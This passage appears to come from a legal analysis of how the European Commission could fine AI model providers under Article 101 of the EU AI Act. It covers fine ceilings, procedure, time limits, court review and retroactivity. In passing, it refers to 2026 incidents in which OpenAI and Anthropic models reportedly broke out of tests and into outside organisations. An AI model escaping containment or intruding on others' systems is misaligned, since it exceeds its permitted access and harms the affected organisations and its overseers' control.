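
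The change matters most for Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If the second half only matched the first, its revenue for the year would be $32.6 billion and its maximum fine about $978 million, seven times the figure for 2025. For any company of this size, the maximum fine equals about eleven days' revenue.

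Article 101 does not specify whether the ceiling applies to each infringement or to all of them together. The Commission could cite the two Facebook fines to justify applying separate ceilings to a breach of Article 55 and a misleading answer about it. A court would still consider whether the total was proportionate.

### Where the 7% figure comes from

The Reuters dispatch in Dunya News put the maximum fine at 7% of global turnover. That ceiling belongs to Article 99, which mainly covers AI systems and which national authorities largely enforce. The law firm guide Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out the different levels:

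| Infringement | Provision | Maximum fine (the higher amount) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | Article 99(3) | €35 million or 7% |
| Breach of other listed duties, such as those of providers of high-risk systems | Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or certification bodies | Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Infringements by providers of general-purpose models | Article 101 | €15 million or 3% |

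The prohibited practices are the uses of AI that Article 5 bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation. A model breaking out of a test is not one of them. Applying the wrong percentage to OpenAI's 2025 revenue would give a maximum fine of $915 million instead of $392 million.

Under Article 101, a model provider that misleads the Commission faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches a substantive duty, for example by neglecting a systemic risk. Article 99, by contrast, sets a lower maximum for misleading information than for breaches of substantive duties.

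### How the Commission sets the amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine within the ceiling, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Act contains no formula for calculating the amount, whereas the Commission's guidelines for competition cases start from a share of the sales concerned and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted.

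The gravity of a breach of Article 55 would probably depend on how dangerous the model was, how clear the warnings were and how many organisations were affected. For a bad answer, the importance of the missing or incorrect fact would matter more. Leaving out a break-in at a hospital would be worse than getting the date of a harmless test wrong. A prompt correction should shorten the infringement and reduce the fine, although General Electric's experience suggests that a fine would still be possible.

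The Commission must also take account of commitments made in a code of practice or in a structured dialogue under Article 93(3). Both companies signed the Code, so they can ask for a lower fine on that basis. The provision refers to commitments "made" and does not specify how much they should count. A signatory has a good claim to a reduction if it followed the Code and still had an accident, but a poor one if it ignored the relevant measure. In the latter case, the Commission might even use the signature as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

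Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which grows each day until a company complies. But its list of powers covers only fines, so the phrase looks like a remnant of earlier drafting. The European Commission repeats the phrase in its 2026 procedural rules, but those rules cannot create a penalty that the Act does not contain. If a company does not reply, the Commission therefore probably has to impose an ordinary fine under the AI Act, rather than the daily penalties available under the Digital Services Act.

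### Preliminary findings and the company's defence

The company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. An earlier draft of the rules gave at least 14 days, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The minimum under the Digital Services Act is also 14 days.

The response must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages, excluding annexes, which may contain only supporting evidence and not further argument. A company that wants to contest the facts, the research exemption and the amount of the fine could struggle to fit its case into 50 pages, so it would have to put much of the detail in the annexes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

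Once the company has the findings, its outside advisers can normally see the Commission's full file. They have one week to ask for a version of any further document to show their client. The Commission may grant this only if the company cannot defend itself properly without the document.

The company has no access to internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. OpenAI therefore probably could not see the panel's private discussion of its incidents, unless the Commission disclosed part of it to prove an infringement.

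### Time limits

If an infringement continues, the five-year period for imposing a fine begins only when the infringement ends. The period runs separately for each infringement, so the Commission could fine a company for a misleading reply given in November 2026 until at least November 2031, even if it were too late to fine the company for the incident described in the reply.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Any step to enforce payment restarts that period, and the period pauses while the company has permission to pay later.

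### Review by the EU courts

A company can challenge a fine before the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A challenge does not by itself suspend the duty to pay.

Under Article 101(5), the EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines. They can replace the Commission's figure with their own, as well as decide whether the decision was lawful, which is all they can do with most Commission decisions. They rarely increase a fine, but in *BASF v Commission* (2007), a case about a vitamin cartel, the General Court withdrew a reduction for cooperation and slightly raised the total.

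### Conduct before 2 August 2026

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* confirms, but Article 101 became applicable only on 2 August 2026. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened between those dates. The 2026 procedural rules do not address conduct from that period.

#### The case against a retroactive fine

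Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The Court of Justice applies this principle to competition fines, and would probably apply it to fines under Article 101 of the AI Act because they are similar. When a Claude model broke into an outside organisation in April 2026, no fine on model providers was applicable under the Act, so Article 49 would probably rule out a fine for the break-in itself.

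*ThyssenKrupp Nirosta v Commission* (2011) supports this argument. The Commission had used newer procedural powers to fine a steel producer for a cartel that broke a treaty and ended before that treaty expired. The Court upheld the decision because both the prohibition and the penalty had been in force when the cartel operated. In the AI cases, only the prohibition was in force at the time of the conduct.

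The companies can also cite the Commission's July 2025 questions and answers about the Code, in which it told signatories that the AI Office would not reproach them for violating the Act if they did not implement every commitment immediately. It would treat them as acting in good faith during the first year and enforce the rules with fines from August 2026. This is much better evidence of an official assurance than an anonymous remark to a journalist. The Commission could answer that it was allowing for early difficulties in complying and had not promised to overlook a company that ignored escapes by its own models.

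#### The case for allowing a fine

The Commission could argue that the companies had fair warning, because the Act already included the 3% ceiling when the EU published it in July 2024. On this view, the delay in fines until August 2026 gave the Commission time to prepare, and it can still fine companies for breaches in the first year. New procedural rules normally apply to earlier events, and the five-year limit in the 2026 rules runs from the date of the conduct, with no exception for that year.

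The companies have the better argument. A ceiling on fines is a rule about punishment, not merely procedure. Knowing that a penalty will apply from a certain date also doesn't make a company liable to it before then. If the legislators had wanted the Commission to punish the first year's conduct later, they could have said so when they postponed Article 101.

#### Infringements that continued

The Commission has a stronger case if an infringement continued after 2 August. An inadequate risk assessment, unlike a break-in, can stay in use for months. EU law generally allows a new rule to apply to the future effects of an existing situation, so the Commission could fine the company for the part of the infringement after that date.

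Stanciuc relays a theory from Bloomberg that risk assessment failed during internal research. This theory is therefore more useful to the Commission than a case about the attacks themselves. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption and prove that the failure lasted into August. Dated updates to the companies' model reports may show when the companies changed their assessments.

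A company could object that the Commission was punishing old conduct as if it were new. The objection would succeed if only the damage continued. For example, OpenAI would not still be breaking the Act just because Hugging Face was still rebuilding servers in August. The Commission would need to identify something the company had a duty to do after 2 August and did not do.

It might also try to include the earlier period in the same fine. In *Rohlena v Czech Republic* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a conviction for continuous domestic abuse that included acts from before the offence existed in its current form. But those acts were already punishable under older provisions, so the case is a poor precedent for a period when the AI Act allowed no fine. The safer course would be to count the duration from 2 August and use earlier events only as evidence of what the company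 knew.

These arguments suggest the following results for the possible infringements, assuming that the Act covers the model concerned and that the Commission can prove intent or negligence.

| Conduct | Is a fine possible? |
|---|---|
| A model broke into an outside organisation before 2 August | Probably not for the break-in itself |
| Staff ignored a warning in May or June | Probably not, but the warning can show what the company knew later |
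| The company reported a serious incident late, but before 2 August | Probably not |
| The company still had not reported a serious incident on 2 August | Probably yes, for the delay after that date |
| The company kept relying on an inadequate risk assessment after 2 August | Probably yes, for the later period |
| The company launched a model after 2 August without addressing an earlier escape | Yes |
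| The company gave a bad answer to the October letter | Yes |

OpenAI released its plan of action on 26 August. If it had corrected its risk assessment by then, the punishable part of any failure would have lasted only 24 days, and the Commission could justify only a modest fine based on duration. If the measures in the plan took until November, the punishable period would be much longer.

Both companies replied to the October letters after Article 101 had become applicable, so the timing problem does not affect their replies. A company can be fined for a false statement about an April 2026 incident as soon as it sends the statement, even if it cannot be fined for the incident itself.
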